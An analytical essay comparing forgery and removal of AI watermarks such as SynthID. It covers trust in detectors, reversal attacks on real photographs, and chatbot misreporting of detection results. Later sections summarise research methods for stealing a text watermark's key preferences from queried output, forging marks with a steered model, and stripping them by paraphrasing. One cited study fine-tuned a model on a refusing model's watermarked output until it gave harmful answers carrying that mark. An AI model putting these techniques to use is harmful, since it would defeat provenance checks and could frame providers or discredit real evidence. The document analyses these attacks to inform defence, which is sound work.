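A forged mark works only if somebody runs a detector and believes the result, and many people do trust detectors. Lead Stories (2026) describes a SynthID mark as a very strong indicator that AI made or changed a picture. In November 2025, Gizmodo told its readers that if Google's chatbot Gemini finds the mark in a photo, "you know it's not real". Ordinary users can now check for themselves, because Google fully released its image and video detector on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

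That trust has limits. When The Intercept (2026) asked Gemini about a White House image of a woman in tears, Gemini first reported signs of Google's AI, then called the same image an authentic photograph. Lead Stories found that Gemini could mix up the results for different images in one chat. These were tool failures, not forgeries, but they give a victim of forgery grounds to challenge a detection. They won't help much with people who have seen only a screenshot of the result.

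A provider that keeps records or fingerprints of its output can defend itself better, but the person running the detector may have no access to them. Wang and colleagues assume that the checker sees only the image, without the prompt or any record of how it was made. Searching the records also takes time, during which the picture spreads, and the public may not believe a company with an obvious interest in denying that it made the picture. A witness is worse off, because they have to persuade a company they may never have dealt with to search on their behalf. Forgery is therefore more alarming when the target is a stranger's photograph than when it is a provider with complete records.

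Another question is whether attackers can forge watermarks at all. Participants in a workshop that Google hosted in June 2023 thought that adding a mark to clean content "seems harder for the attacker", especially when the mark depends on a secret key. Li and colleagues quote this view and reject it, having forged image marks without the key. The success rate of such attacks varies widely between schemes.

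### Looking for a real case

A brief search of news reports and the wider web found no documented case of someone forging a keyed watermark to deceive people. In the closest case, Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector labelled five images shared by British politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests a problem with the tool rather than an attack. Even so, the politicians had little but their own word to dispute the result, as a forger's victim would.

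Visible marks are much easier to fake than invisible ones, and fact-checkers already allow for that. When Annie Lab (2025) checked a viral video, it noted that anyone can add the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, to authentic footage. It then checked Google's "About this image" tab, which labelled the video "Made with Google AI". A forger who could produce that label too would defeat the check that fact-checkers use when they don't trust the logo.

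The lack of known cases is some evidence that forgery is rare, because victims have a reason to complain, as the politicians did. But a successful forgery looks exactly like a correct detection, so a fact-checker who accepts the result has no reason to investigate further. The opportunity is also recent, since a forger had far fewer people to fool before Google fully released its detector.

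## The view that it depends on what the mark is taken to prove

When watermarks are often removed, people can still trust a detector that finds one, but they learn much less when it finds nothing. Frequent forgery makes a detected mark less trustworthy, but has little effect on what people learn when the detector finds nothing. People who take the third view therefore won't rank the two attacks until they know which result someone means to rely on and what that person thinks it proves.

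### A thousand disputed images

Suppose people are arguing about 1,000 images, and one provider's system made 500 of them. The provider's detector finds the mark on 95 percent of its own images and wrongly finds it on 0.1 percent of the others. With no attack, it finds the mark on an average of 475.5 images, and 475 of those are the provider's. It finds no mark on the other 524.5, of which 499.5 came from elsewhere.

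If attackers strip the mark from 60 percent of the provider's images, the detector still finds it on 190 of the 200 they left alone. The provider's other 310 images are mixed in with the unmarked ones. If attackers instead forge the mark on 20 percent of the images from elsewhere, the detector flags 100 forgeries along with 475 genuine images.

| | How often a found mark is right | How often a missing mark is right |
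|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| Attackers strip 60% of the provider's images | 99.7% | 61.7% |
| Attackers forge the mark on 20% of the others | 82.6% | 94.1% |

A "right" answer tells us only whether the image came from this provider. An image without the mark may still come from another company's AI.

The rates of 60 and 20 percent are made up, so the table doesn't show that removal is the worse attack. Each successful attack of either kind turns about one right answer into a wrong one. The 300 removals add 285 errors, since the detector would have missed 15 of those images anyway, and the 100 forgeries add almost exactly 100. Counting errors can't settle which attack matters more, because that depends on what people do with each answer.

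Which attack matters more also depends on where the images come from. If the provider made only 50 of the 1,000, the same rate of forgery means a found mark is correct just 20 percent of the time, while the same rate of removal lowers the reliability of a missing mark only from 99.7 to 96.8 percent. If the provider made 900, forgery has little effect, since a found mark is still correct 97.7 percent of the time, but removal lowers the reliability of a missing mark from 69 to 15 percent. Forgery is therefore a bigger risk for a picture desk that mostly receives genuine photographs than for someone sorting a feed full of one company's output.

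Providers differ in how they explain a missing mark. Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* says that if the tool doesn't detect SynthID, Google's AI did not create or edit the image. In the example, that reading is wrong about one time in twenty with no attack and nearly two times in five after the removals. The same page also says that the mark may not survive many alterations. Anthropic is more careful and lists reasons text from Claude might test as unmarked, such as heavy editing, a very short passage or an older model.

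### When outsiders can get at the detector

Gowal and colleagues, who built Google's image watermark, rank the threats by who can use the encoder that adds the mark and the decoder that looks for it. They consider three settings. A company can keep both networks private, perhaps letting outsiders submit images for checking. It can sell marking and checking as a service, which lets customers compare images before and after marking. Or it can publish one or both networks for anyone to download.

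Gowal and colleagues argue that as access widens, removal becomes "less relevant" as a threat because it is so easy. Someone with the decoder can calculate an attack directly, and a single pattern of pixel changes sometimes hides the mark in many images. False positives become more important, and the provider can still guard against them by choosing the mark's hidden message with a private key. An attacker who gets the decoder to report a mark then also needs a message that the provider would recognise as its own.

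This ranking reflects where a defender's effort is most useful, and it doesn't measure harm. Someone who would put removal first could draw the opposite lesson and refuse to publish the decoder. But the reasoning supports the third view in one respect, because once anyone can erase the mark at will, a missing mark proves very little, and defenders can only protect the meaning of a mark that is found.

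The detector Google released to the public in October 2026 accepts images for checking but doesn't give users the network itself. Even that carries some risk. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report published in February, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn of "oracle attacks", in which somebody works out how a watermark behaves by repeatedly querying its detector. They want extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company opens its detector to everyone. Google's chatbot, Gemini, limits each user to about ten image checks a day, which slows attackers, but less so if they use several accounts.

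### Real photographs with a genuine mark

The example assumed that every image either came from the provider or didn't, but editing tools make that distinction less clear. According to Digital Camera World's *Google Photos now watermarks all AI-generated content using SynthID*, Google's photo app adds the mark when somebody edits a picture with an AI tool such as Magic Editor. If a father uses it to erase a stranger from a photograph of his daughter's birthday, the detector will correctly find the mark, even though the photograph shows a birthday that really happened.

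The fake picture of Mitch McConnell on life support was an easier case. The Next Web called the evidence "entirely fabricated". AI made the picture and the scene never took place, so it didn't matter which of these facts people took the mark to prove.

Providers are fairly open about this limit. Google says a detected mark means its AI created or edited "all or part" of the image. Anthropic says its text mark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". Nor can the mark be used to tell what happened to the text afterwards, such as whether someone shortened it or mixed it with other writing. The European marking duty has the same ambiguity, because it covers content that AI has generated or manipulated and allows the same mark for both.

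People whose work AI has only polished dislike that ambiguity. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned press offices that using Claude to tidy or translate a release written by a person could leave an AI signature on it. Complex, a culture magazine, quoted the lawyer Peter Harrell, who complained that a copy edit would "watermark my (human written, AI-copy edited) text as AI". Anthropic says a light copy edit may leave too little of the mark to detect, but Harrell's objection still applies to heavier edits. His objection only makes sense if "marked" means "written by AI", which shows that one well-informed reader understands the mark that way.

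A watermark can show that someone edited a photograph with AI, but not what they changed. Iranian media published a picture of Mojtaba Khamenei, who had not appeared in public since becoming Iran's supreme leader, and it fuelled speculation about his condition. Deccan Herald's *Did Iran use AI on 'unseen' Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei's photo?* quotes a social media post reporting that SynthID had found signs of editing with Google's AI. If the detection was correct, somebody may have sharpened an old portrait or made a sick man look healthy, and the mark would be the same in both cases.

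Alimardani (2026) explains in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* why that difference can matter a great deal. In April 2026, President Trump posted a collage of eight women whom he believed Iran was about to execute. The photographs were real, but they had stylised black backgrounds and the smoothed skin typical of AI retouching. Iran's judiciary dismissed the claim about executions as fake news, and an Iranian embassy mocked the collage with a grid of eight AI-invented women. Alimardani distinguishes enhancement, which starts from a photograph of a real person, from generation, which need not. Many viewers couldn't tell that the two grids were different kinds of image. No watermark was involved, but a mark that means "AI created or edited this" would have been correct on both.

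Suppose that, in the example of the thousand images, 100 of the provider's 500 are real photographs that somebody retouched with its AI. With no attack, the detector finds the mark on 95 of them. A person who takes a found mark to mean "this provider's AI touched this" is still right 99.9 percent of the time. A person who takes it to mean "this is fake" is right for only 380 of the 475.5 detections, or 80 percent. That is slightly less accurate than the first reading was after the 100 forgeries.

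### Reversal attacks

Somebody can also create this confusion deliberately. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic. In their main example, the attacker takes a real photograph they want to discredit, uses an AI editor's "fill" or "erase" tool on an unimportant detail, and saves the result. The editor adds its watermark and a signed record stating, accurately, that AI changed part of the picture. The attacker then spreads this version. Anyone who checks it with a tool that reads only the watermark learns that the picture is AI-generated or AI-modified, and many will conclude that the event it shows never happened.

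Young and colleagues describe a variation in which somebody feeds a real photograph to a generator, gets a similar synthetic picture back, and uses the correct finding that the copy is AI-generated to dispute the original. The attacker doesn't need the key, a copied pattern or any technical skill, and doesn't have to alter the original. Young and colleagues discuss this as an attack on detectors that look for traces of AI in general, but a watermark detector would give the same correct answer about the copy.

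The reverse direction takes more work. The attacker generates a picture, strips its watermark and signed record, and uses a stolen certificate to sign a new record that lists a camera as the source. A checker will catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the checker's list of trusted signers is up to date. Here the attacker has to remove a watermark, but most of the deception comes from the false record.

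Reversal weakens part of the case for putting forgery first. Wang and colleagues worry that a forger could discredit an authentic photograph by making it test as AI-generated. As long as a small edit in an ordinary app has the same effect, an attacker with that aim has little reason to forge a mark, and an unforgeable mark won't stop them. The removal-first view has a similar weakness, because a deceiver can avoid marks by using a model that never adds them.

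A forger can still do some things that an editor can't. A provider's system may refuse to edit a vile image, so anyone who wants to tie the company to such an image would have to forge its mark. Forgery is also the only way to put another customer's identifying mark on a picture without using that customer's account. Google notes that minor alterations might not carry a detectable watermark, so a very small edit may not be enough for a reversal.

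Reversal works less well on text than on images. Changing a corner of an image leaves its subject intact, but a text mark exists only in the words the model chose, so an attacker who wanted a strong mark on somebody's article would have to let the model rewrite most of it. The victim could then show that the published original has different words.

### Showing the public only what a tool can confirm

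Young and colleagues propose dealing with reversal mainly by changing what checking tools display. They imagine a provider that generates and signs its media on secure servers and protects each file with a signed record, a watermark and a stored fingerprint. Each check can succeed, fail, conflict with another or be unavailable, and they list 60 combinations of results. They count 20 as high-confidence, meaning the tool can confirm both that the file is unchanged since signing and that the record is the one the signer attached.

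Those 20 combinations fall into two situations. In the first, which covers 16 of them, the signed record is still attached to the file, its signature is valid, and its hash matches the file. A hash is a short code computed from the file's contents, and in practice any change to the contents changes the code. In the second, which covers the other four, the record is missing, but the watermark contains a reference number that leads to a stored copy of the record, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

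The watermark therefore works as a pointer, and the signature and hash supply the proof. This also catches a simple forgery. If somebody copies a mark from one picture to another, the reference number leads to the first picture's record, whose hash doesn't match the second picture.

How the proposal handles reversal depends on whether the attacker keeps the signed record. If the record is still there, the tool can show a small copy of the original photograph and highlight the region that AI changed, so viewers can judge whether the edit matters. If the attacker takes a screenshot to remove the record, the watermark may survive, but the hash no longer matches. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and a tool that follows this advice would not label the photograph as AI.

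This rule has a serious drawback, because people value watermarks for surviving screenshots and compression, which a hash does not. The McConnell fake spread through screenshots, so a public tool that followed the rule would have withheld the result that exposed it. Young and colleagues would let forensic investigators see weaker signals, so a professional fact-checker could still have debunked the picture, but somebody who saw it in a family group chat could not have checked it alone. They also accept that a tool might show weaker signals to the public if it keeps them clearly separate from stronger ones.

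The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* calls it sobering that only 20 of the 60 combinations reach high confidence. That figure counts kinds of outcome, some far more common than others, so it isn't a success rate. Young and colleagues expect that, until many more cameras and programs attach signed records, most files will fall into the group about which a tool can confirm nothing.

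The proposal is also limited by their assumption that servers are secure. On an ordinary computer, the owner can tamper with the program that writes the record, so a valid signature may cover a false statement. Plain text has nowhere to keep a record. As signed records become common, people may grow suspicious of pictures without them, including those taken by witnesses to human rights abuses who had no suitable camera. Young and colleagues raise this danger and suggest that tools might later need to show users when a picture's origin can't be determined.

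The proposal would also work only if the popular tools adopted it, since an attacker can send people to whichever tool gives the most damaging result. Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow its own advice, according to The Decoder. Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics at Berkeley who took no part in the study, thinks industry-wide adoption would make it significantly harder to deceive the public, though skilled attackers could still do so.

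### Wrong answers from the checking tool

Sometimes the software that reports on a mark fails even when the mark is sound. In January 2026, the White House posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* recounts how its reporters gave Gemini the White House image, a cropped copy of it and the earlier version, and asked it to look for SynthID. Gemini reported that Google's AI had probably generated or modified the first two, and that the third appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on those results.

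A few hours later, Google told the reporters that it couldn't reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House image "an authentic photograph", and described the weeping woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, Gemini did refer to SynthID and reported that Google's AI had not made the image. Google never explained the discrepancy.

The second answer was wrong whether or not the image carried a watermark, because nobody disputed that someone had doctored it. A White House spokesperson had replied to questions with "The memes will continue." Either of the other answers could be correct, since Gemini may have reported a watermark that wasn't there or later missed one that was. The reporters couldn't find out which, because at the time the public could reach the detector only through Gemini. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification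 to the Gemini app* explains that the chatbot checks for the watermark and then adds "its own reasoning", so users see Gemini's account of the result rather than the result itself.

In July, the fact-checker Schenk traced a different failure to Gemini repeating its first answer about a watermark when asked about a second file in the same chat. *Warning* describes his test, which used a robot picture made by Gemini, an ordinary photograph of a person, and a short video of each. He opened four chats, uploaded one file to each and asked about the watermark, then uploaded a file of the opposite kind and asked again. Across the four chats, Gemini wrongly reported two genuine files as marked and two AI-made files as unmarked. Colleagues got the same results with other files. Google told Schenk on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and his own tests appeared to confirm this.

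That fault doesn't obviously explain the January case, in which Gemini gave different answers about files from the same upload. Both failures show the danger of putting a chatbot between the detector and the public. Schenk suggests this design caused the July fault. OpenAI's checker was a separate website from the start, and Google now has one too.

A separate website doesn't prevent every mistake. Google's detector was probably at fault when it flagged the pictures of British politicians that Full Fact investigated. A person can also sincerely deny using AI and be wrong, because some photo apps apply AI touch-ups without the user realising it, as Young and colleagues point out. An outsider therefore can't tell from an honest denial alone whether the detector raised a false alarm, an app edited the picture automatically or someone forged the mark.

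### Which of these is forgery

In all of these cases, a tool can report AI in a picture of a real event, but only one involves a forged mark on content that the provider did not produce.

| What happened | Is the mark in the file? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Someone forges the mark on a real photograph | Yes, a counterfeit | A mark that outsiders can't copy or imitate |
| Someone makes a small AI edit to discredit the photograph | Yes, a genuine one | Showing what the edit changed |
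| The photographer retouches the picture with AI | Yes, a genuine one | Showing what the edit changed |
| Someone generates a similar picture and tests that | Only in the copy | Comparing the copy with the original |
| The detector raises a false alarm | No | A stricter threshold |
| The chatbot misreports the detector's result | Possibly | Repairing the software |

A provider that keeps records could distinguish the first two rows. It should find no record of producing the file after a forgery, but after a reversal it should find that somebody uploaded a photograph and asked for a small change. That would clear the photograph, but only if the provider checked its records and people believed its account.

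Better protection against forgery helps only in the first row. A campaign to discredit real photographs could succeed through the second or fourth row even if the watermark were mathematically unforgeable. The false alarms and the software faults can happen without an attacker.

### How people read the result

The disagreement therefore depends on whether people read a found mark as "AI touched this" or as "this is fake". If they read it as "AI touched this", a reversal gains the attacker little, because viewers will ask what AI changed before they dismiss the picture. A forged mark would still be false, but it would harm a witness less. If they read it as "this is fake", even a correct detection can mislead them, and more people will be misled as ordinary photo software adds more AI.

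Journalists have explained the mark in both ways. Gizmodo told readers that a picture with a SynthID mark is "not real". *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* (Bea, 2026) describes the tool as a way to check whether an image "has been created or manipulated", which is closer to what the mark can prove. Lawmakers have started to distinguish between the two. Under California's AI Transparency Act, as Young and colleagues summarise it, large platforms must from January 2027 tell users when reliable data indicates that AI generated or "substantially altered" a picture. The word "substantially" would exempt the birthday party photo with the stranger erased, provided that the data records how large the edit was, which a bare watermark doesn't do.

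There is some reason to expect the harsher reading when people already want to disbelieve a picture. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how social media users attacked authentic news photographs from Tehran with technical-looking images. Two specialists thought one set of these images, colourful "heatmaps", looked wrong, and one of them believed AI had made them. The photographer, Erfan Kouchari, posted his original and edited versions side by side, showing the same three people in the same positions, but predicted that this wouldn't help. In another case, an account ran a forensic test on a screenshot of an Instagram post and announced that a *New York Times* photograph was a fabrication, in a thread that drew more than 600,000 views.

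Nobody forged or even detected a watermark in these cases. They suggest that people who are already suspicious would find a detected mark very persuasive, since it would be real technical evidence, while these attackers had only imitations of it. But anlen and Alimardani chose the cases because detection went wrong in them, so the cases can't show how most people respond to a correct and clearly worded result.

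An experiment could show people untouched photographs, photographs with a trivial AI edit, photographs in which AI changed something important, and scenes that AI invented. For each picture, researchers would randomly give the viewer no label, a short label such as "made or edited with AI", or a fuller label that highlighted the edited region. They would then ask whether the event had taken place. Asking only whether AI was involved wouldn't be enough, because a person can answer yes and still believe what the picture shows.

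The most useful comparison would be how many viewers believe the photographs with trivial edits when the label is present and when it is absent. Suppose 80 percent believe such a photograph without a label. If 75 percent still believe it with the short label, most people are reading the mark as "AI touched this". If only 30 percent do, most are reading it as "this is fake", and providers should worry about forgery and reversal before they try to make the mark harder to remove. If the fuller label restored belief in these photographs without making the invented scenes more credible, that would support the display that Young and colleagues recommend.

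The same experiment should test a missing mark by telling some viewers that a tool had found no AI watermark. If this made them noticeably more likely to believe an invented scene, attackers would gain from removing marks despite any warning on a help page. People could well make both mistakes, treating a found mark as proof of a fake and a missing one as proof of a real photograph. In that case the third view would give no reason to neglect either attack, and which matters more would depend on the mix of images and the harm each error causes.

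Some viewers should see the result only as a screenshot in someone else's post, because many people will encounter it that way, and some of the pictures should show subjects that viewers already take sides on. For text, researchers could give teachers an essay with a positive detection and ask what they think the student did. Young and colleagues call for research on how people understand a mixture of content with and without records of its origin, both now and over the longer term. Reactions may change over time, since people who are alarmed by a mark while it is rare on real photographs may stop being alarmed once their own holiday pictures carry it.

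## How hard each attack is without the key: text

How badly a forged mark would mislead people matters much less if hardly anyone can make one. For text, removal looks like the easier attack, because blind edits pull a marked passage's detection score back towards chance but can't lift an ordinary passage's score above it. Researchers disagree about how much easier removal is for an attacker who can query a provider's model but has neither the key nor the model's weights. Such an attacker can forge green-list marks about as well as remove them. Simple rewriting usually removes the marks made by SynthID-Text, the scheme behind Google's and Anthropic's text marks. Attempts to forge those marks have mostly failed, although one 2025 study reports high success.

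### Why a reused key leaks

A provider marks many answers with one key, so the same context always produces the same preferences. The context is the earlier text that the program feeds into its scrambling function, usually the last few tokens. Suppose the context is a single token, the scheme adds 2 to the score of every green token, and green words normally make up half of what follows "old". If an unmarked model follows "old" with "house" 10 percent of the time, the marked model does so about 18 percent of the time when "house" is green and about 2 percent when it is red. An attacker can't tell which it is from a single answer, but can from a few hundred uses of "old". By comparing enough marked text with ordinary text, the attacker can build a rough table of the key's preferences and doesn't need the key.

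The table fills much more slowly when the context is longer. A vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10,000 contexts of one token but a trillion of three. Real writing uses only a tiny share of that trillion, yet an attacker will still see most of the contexts that do occur too rarely to learn anything from them.

SynthID-Text leaks for the same reason, though less obviously. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) explains that several keys each assign a 0 or a 1 to every candidate token, depending on the tokens before it, and the tournament favours tokens with 1s. The detector averages these values over the text. The scheme leaves the model's probabilities unchanged only on average over all possible keys. Under the particular keys a provider uses, each context has a fixed bias that an attacker can learn.

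### Why rewriting needs no knowledge

A paraphrasing model makes many edits without the key, so the only evidence left is in the stretches it copies unchanged. A token there counts only if its whole context also survived. If a rewrite changes 30 percent of the tokens, scattered at random, about 49 percent of positions keep both their token and a one-token context. With a four-token context, only 17 percent do. A longer context therefore makes a watermark easier to erase, although it also makes the watermark harder to learn.

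Longer texts also make removal harder and forgery easier. With green and red lists of equal size, a text that is 60 percent green scores 2.8 at 200 tokens, below the usual threshold, and 6.3 at 1,000 tokens, above it. Somebody who weakens a mark to 60 percent green has therefore removed it only from the shorter text, while a forger who reaches 60 percent succeeds only on the longer one.

### The first forgeries

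In the earliest large experiment, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*) trained a model to produce the mark by itself. They had Llama 2 7B, a small open model, write 640,000 marked passages of 256 tokens each, then trained a copy of the model on them. When the watermark used a one-token context, the copy's typical passage had a p-value (the chance that unmarked text would score as high) below one in a million. With a two-token context, the typical p-value was about 0.1, which is too high to meet any sensible detection threshold.

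Gu and colleagues conclude that marks with a longer context can still be learned, but take more data and training. In a related experiment, the copy learned from the marked model's full probabilities instead of its text, and training it five times as long reduced the typical p-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

They also tried an actual forgery. The victim was a chat version of Llama 2 that gave no harmful answers to a set of toxic questions. They trained another model, Alpaca-7B, on the victim's harmless watermarked answers, and it then gave harmful answers to 71 percent of the same questions. These answers carried traces of the victim's watermark, with a median p-value of 0.002 at a median length of 593 tokens. This showed that forgery is possible, but even with a threshold that allows one false alarm in 1,000, at least half of the forgeries would have tested as unmarked.

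Two months later, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) of ETH Zurich described a cheap forgery attack in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*. They collected 30,000 answers of up to 800 tokens from watermarked versions of Llama, which would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024. Without access to the detector, they counted tokens in the answers to build a table of the watermark's preferences, then used it to steer a different open model, Mistral 7B, towards tokens that were probably green. A forgery counted as a success only if it passed a detector set to one false alarm in 1,000 and GPT-4 rated the writing at least 6.5 out of 10.

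The main target was a green-list variant that its designers had recommended as the most promising and others had thought safe from forgery. Between 80 and 86 percent of forgeries succeeded on creative writing and book reports. The success rate was just as high on harmful requests, including when the victim was a Llama model that had refused them all. The attack was nearly as effective with 10,000 answers as with 30,000. When Jovanović and colleagues tightened the detector to one false alarm in a million, success on creative writing and book reports fell only to between 64 and 79 percent.

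The same study found that removal is not always easy. On marked texts of more than 1,000 tokens, DIPPER, a popular paraphrasing model, removed this mark at most 3 percent of the time, and ChatGPT paraphrases removed it at most 20 percent of the time. When the attackers used their table in reverse to steer DIPPER away from green tokens, it succeeded 76 to 90 percent of the time. So for long texts under this scheme, the remover needed the same stolen knowledge as the forger. On texts below 400 tokens, plain paraphrasing already worked reasonably well.

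### Later tests of green lists

Other teams have had much less success with the 2024 forgery method. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested many attacks under the same rules, and at most 1 percent of this method's forgeries passed the detector. *DITTO* (An, Park and colleagues, 2025) reported between 4 and 28 percent. Neither team reproduced the original conditions. The ETH Zurich team had added 4 to the score of each green token, while *DITTO* added 3 and *MarkSec* added 2. Adding less makes the pattern fainter and harder to learn, which probably explains part of the difference, though the models and the amount of data may also have mattered.

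A newer method, De-Mark, did far better in the same benchmark. Detectors accepted 98 to 100 percent of its forgeries, though only 47 to 64 percent also passed an automatic check of writing quality. Asking an ordinary language model to reword marked text removed a green-list mark and kept acceptable quality in 57 to 78 percent of cases, so forgery was not much less successful than removal. This comparison overstates forgery's success a little, because the version of De-Mark in the benchmark reads the model's scores for candidate tokens, which many services don't reveal. But when An and colleagues tried a version that works from text alone, detectors still accepted 70 to 90 percent of its forgeries at a nominal rate of one false alarm in 1,000, though this test didn't check quality.

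### Tests of SynthID-Text

When the ETH Zurich team published its first attack in February 2024, it knew of no company watermarking text. That May, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that it was adding SynthID to text in the Gemini app. In December, Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) tried the same forgery method on a Llama model they had watermarked with Google's published scheme (*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*). With 30,000 answers, only 4 percent of the forgeries succeeded.

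They added the scheme's features one at a time to find out why. Against a simple green-list mark with a three-token context, the forger succeeded 82 percent of the time. Lengthening the context by one token cut this to 15 percent, and choosing tokens by tournament cut it to 9 percent. The last feature, which switches the watermark off when a context repeats within an answer, cut it to 4 percent. This feature is meant to protect the quality of the text, but it also leaves fewer marked words for an attacker to learn from.

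The attack's success rose to 15 percent with 90,000 answers, which would cost about $126 at the earlier price. It fell back to 5 percent when the team switched to a detector trained on examples of the marked model's own writing. That detector responds partly to the model's style, which a forger using a different model doesn't reproduce, but it gives a weaker guarantee about false alarms. *TextSeal* (2026) doesn't use a trained detector and instead compares the score with the score expected by chance.

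Removal was easy by comparison. DIPPER alone, with no stolen knowledge, erased the mark from texts of about 1,000 tokens more than 90 percent of the time. Li and colleagues later got similar results by simply having a language model reword the text. Across two marked models, the detector found the mark in 192 of 200 passages before the attack. Rewording removed it from 178 of them, and 170 of the results passed the quality check. A more technical attack, which edits individual tokens, removed the mark from 186 of 191 passages but left only 49 in acceptable condition, so a high removal rate is of little use without a check on the text's quality. On another set of prompts, the detector found the mark in only 113 of 200 passages before any attack.

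Other studies also found this mark fragile. Han, Li and colleagues showed in *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID* (2025) that paraphrasing marked text, pasting it into other text, or translating it into another language and back can make the mark much harder to detect. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) describes work by Diaa and colleagues, who trained paraphrasing models to remove watermarks. The models erased every watermark tested with almost no loss of quality, and also worked on schemes they hadn't been trained against. Omidi, Dong and Wang prove in *Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack* that the simplest SynthID-Text detector, which takes a plain average, becomes vulnerable as the number of tournament rounds increases.

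### The study that did forge it

Ten months after the ETH Zurich team asked whether forgery by training would do better than counting, An and colleagues reported that it did. They trained a small Llama model on about 10,000 watermarked answers, measured how this shifted its word probabilities, and applied that shift to a copy without the training as it generated text. On creative writing, a SynthID-Text detector set to one false alarm in 1,000 accepted 80 to 87 percent of the results as watermarked.

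That result may not hold generally, so it doesn't show that forging SynthID-Text is about as easy as removing it. On book reports, the same attack succeeded only 8 percent of the time with one model and 1 percent with another. The training answers came from the same collection of prompts as the creative writing test, so the forger may have learned few contexts beyond those that creative writing uses.

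The detector's threshold is also suspect. It was supposed to give one false alarm in 1,000, but it flagged 2 to 10 percent of the untouched models' writing as marked. The book-report forgeries therefore did little better than text that nobody had forged. The creative writing result is far too large for false alarms to explain, but the stated rate of one in 1,000 is wrong for that result too.

An and colleagues judged quality by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another model, and their forgeries scored well. However, Gu and colleagues warned that repetitive text also scores well. When Li and colleagues applied a stricter quality check to forged green-list marks, about half of the successes no longer counted. A stricter check might have a similar effect on An and colleagues' results.

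*DITTO* also raises the concern that developers could forge a provider's mark unintentionally. When An and colleagues only trained models on the marked answers, without trying to strengthen the mark, about a third of the models' creative writing still tested as marked. Developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, and some could end up distributing such a model.

Forgery methods have kept improving. In *Beyond A Fixed Seal*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) vary how they use the stolen preferences from one token to the next, because an attacker knows some contexts much better than others. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trains a forger on a limited number of pairs, each a human text and a watermarked rewrite of it, which could make collecting samples much cheaper. A defence that relies on attackers needing 90,000 answers may therefore soon stop working.

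### Traces in learned forgeries

Gaps in a forger's table can expose the forgery. The provider's program can compute the right preferences for every context, but a forger has learned them only for contexts that appeared in the samples. Forged text therefore tends to be strongly marked after common phrases and close to chance after rare ones. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) presents a statistical test based on this difference.

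The test checks whether green tokens appear more often after contexts that are common in ordinary writing. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) describes its two versions. The simpler one assumes that tokens are independent. That assumption can fail because common phrases often leave a model little choice of next word, so even genuine text may show some relationship between how common a context is and how often a green token follows it. The other version compares the text with new text that the provider's model writes from the same opening.

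The test needs a lot of text. Suppose the correlation between green tokens and common contexts is 0.1 in forged text and zero in genuine text, and the provider accepts wrongly flagging 1 in 100 genuine texts as forged. The test would catch about 46 percent of forgeries at 500 tokens, 80 percent at 1,000 and nearly all at 3,000. These figures are illustrative, but the study measures the test over the same range of 500 to 3,000 tokens. The test's designers also applied it to 2,000 attempts to forge SynthID-Text. It raised false alarms about as often as the theory predicts and caught forgeries reliably when it had enough text.

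The forgeries in those experiments averaged about 450 tokens, so a provider might have to combine several from the same source. That would work against a spam campaign but not against a single damaging paragraph, which is probably what someone trying to embarrass a company would use.

The test requires knowing which tokens are green, so only somebody with the key can run it, and outsiders can't check a provider's claim that a text is forged. Failing to find traces of forgery doesn't prove that a text is genuine. A forger with a fuller table leaves fewer traces, one with a leaked key leaves none, and one who knows about the test can try to hide them. The test also can't detect a change of a word or two in a genuine answer, because the provider's model chose nearly all the words.

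The ETH Zurich team tested SynthID-Text forgeries made by counting, but didn't establish whether forgeries made by training would show the same traces. An and colleagues didn't answer that question either, because they didn't examine defences.

### Cost, skill and reliability

| | Removal by rewriting | Forgery by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text needed | Only the passage itself | 10,000 to 90,000 answers in the tests on SynthID-Text |
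| Cost | One pass through a free model | $42 for 30,000 answers at early 2024 prices, plus computing |
| Skill | Asking another model to reword | Running research code on a modified open model |
| Text length | Short texts are easier | Long texts are easier but show clearer traces |
| Success against SynthID-Text | Over 90 percent for both Jovanović and colleagues and Li and colleagues | 4 to 15 percent for Jovanović and colleagues, 1 to 87 percent for An and colleagues |

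Money is not much of an obstacle to either attack, but forging a watermark takes more skill than removing one. Anyone who can use a chatbot can ask it to reword an essay to remove the watermark. A forger has to collect thousands of answers without the provider noticing, then run a model that somebody has altered. Most students and angry customers couldn't do that, but a competent programmer could, and a government certainly could.

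Forgery is more dangerous than its success rates make it look, because a forger often needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently has a 15 percent chance of success, somebody who publishes twenty forged texts has a 96 percent chance that at least one will test as marked, and the failures will probably go unnoticed. A student who removes marks has to succeed every time. If rewriting works 93 percent of the time, the student has slightly less than an even chance of getting ten rewritten essays through.

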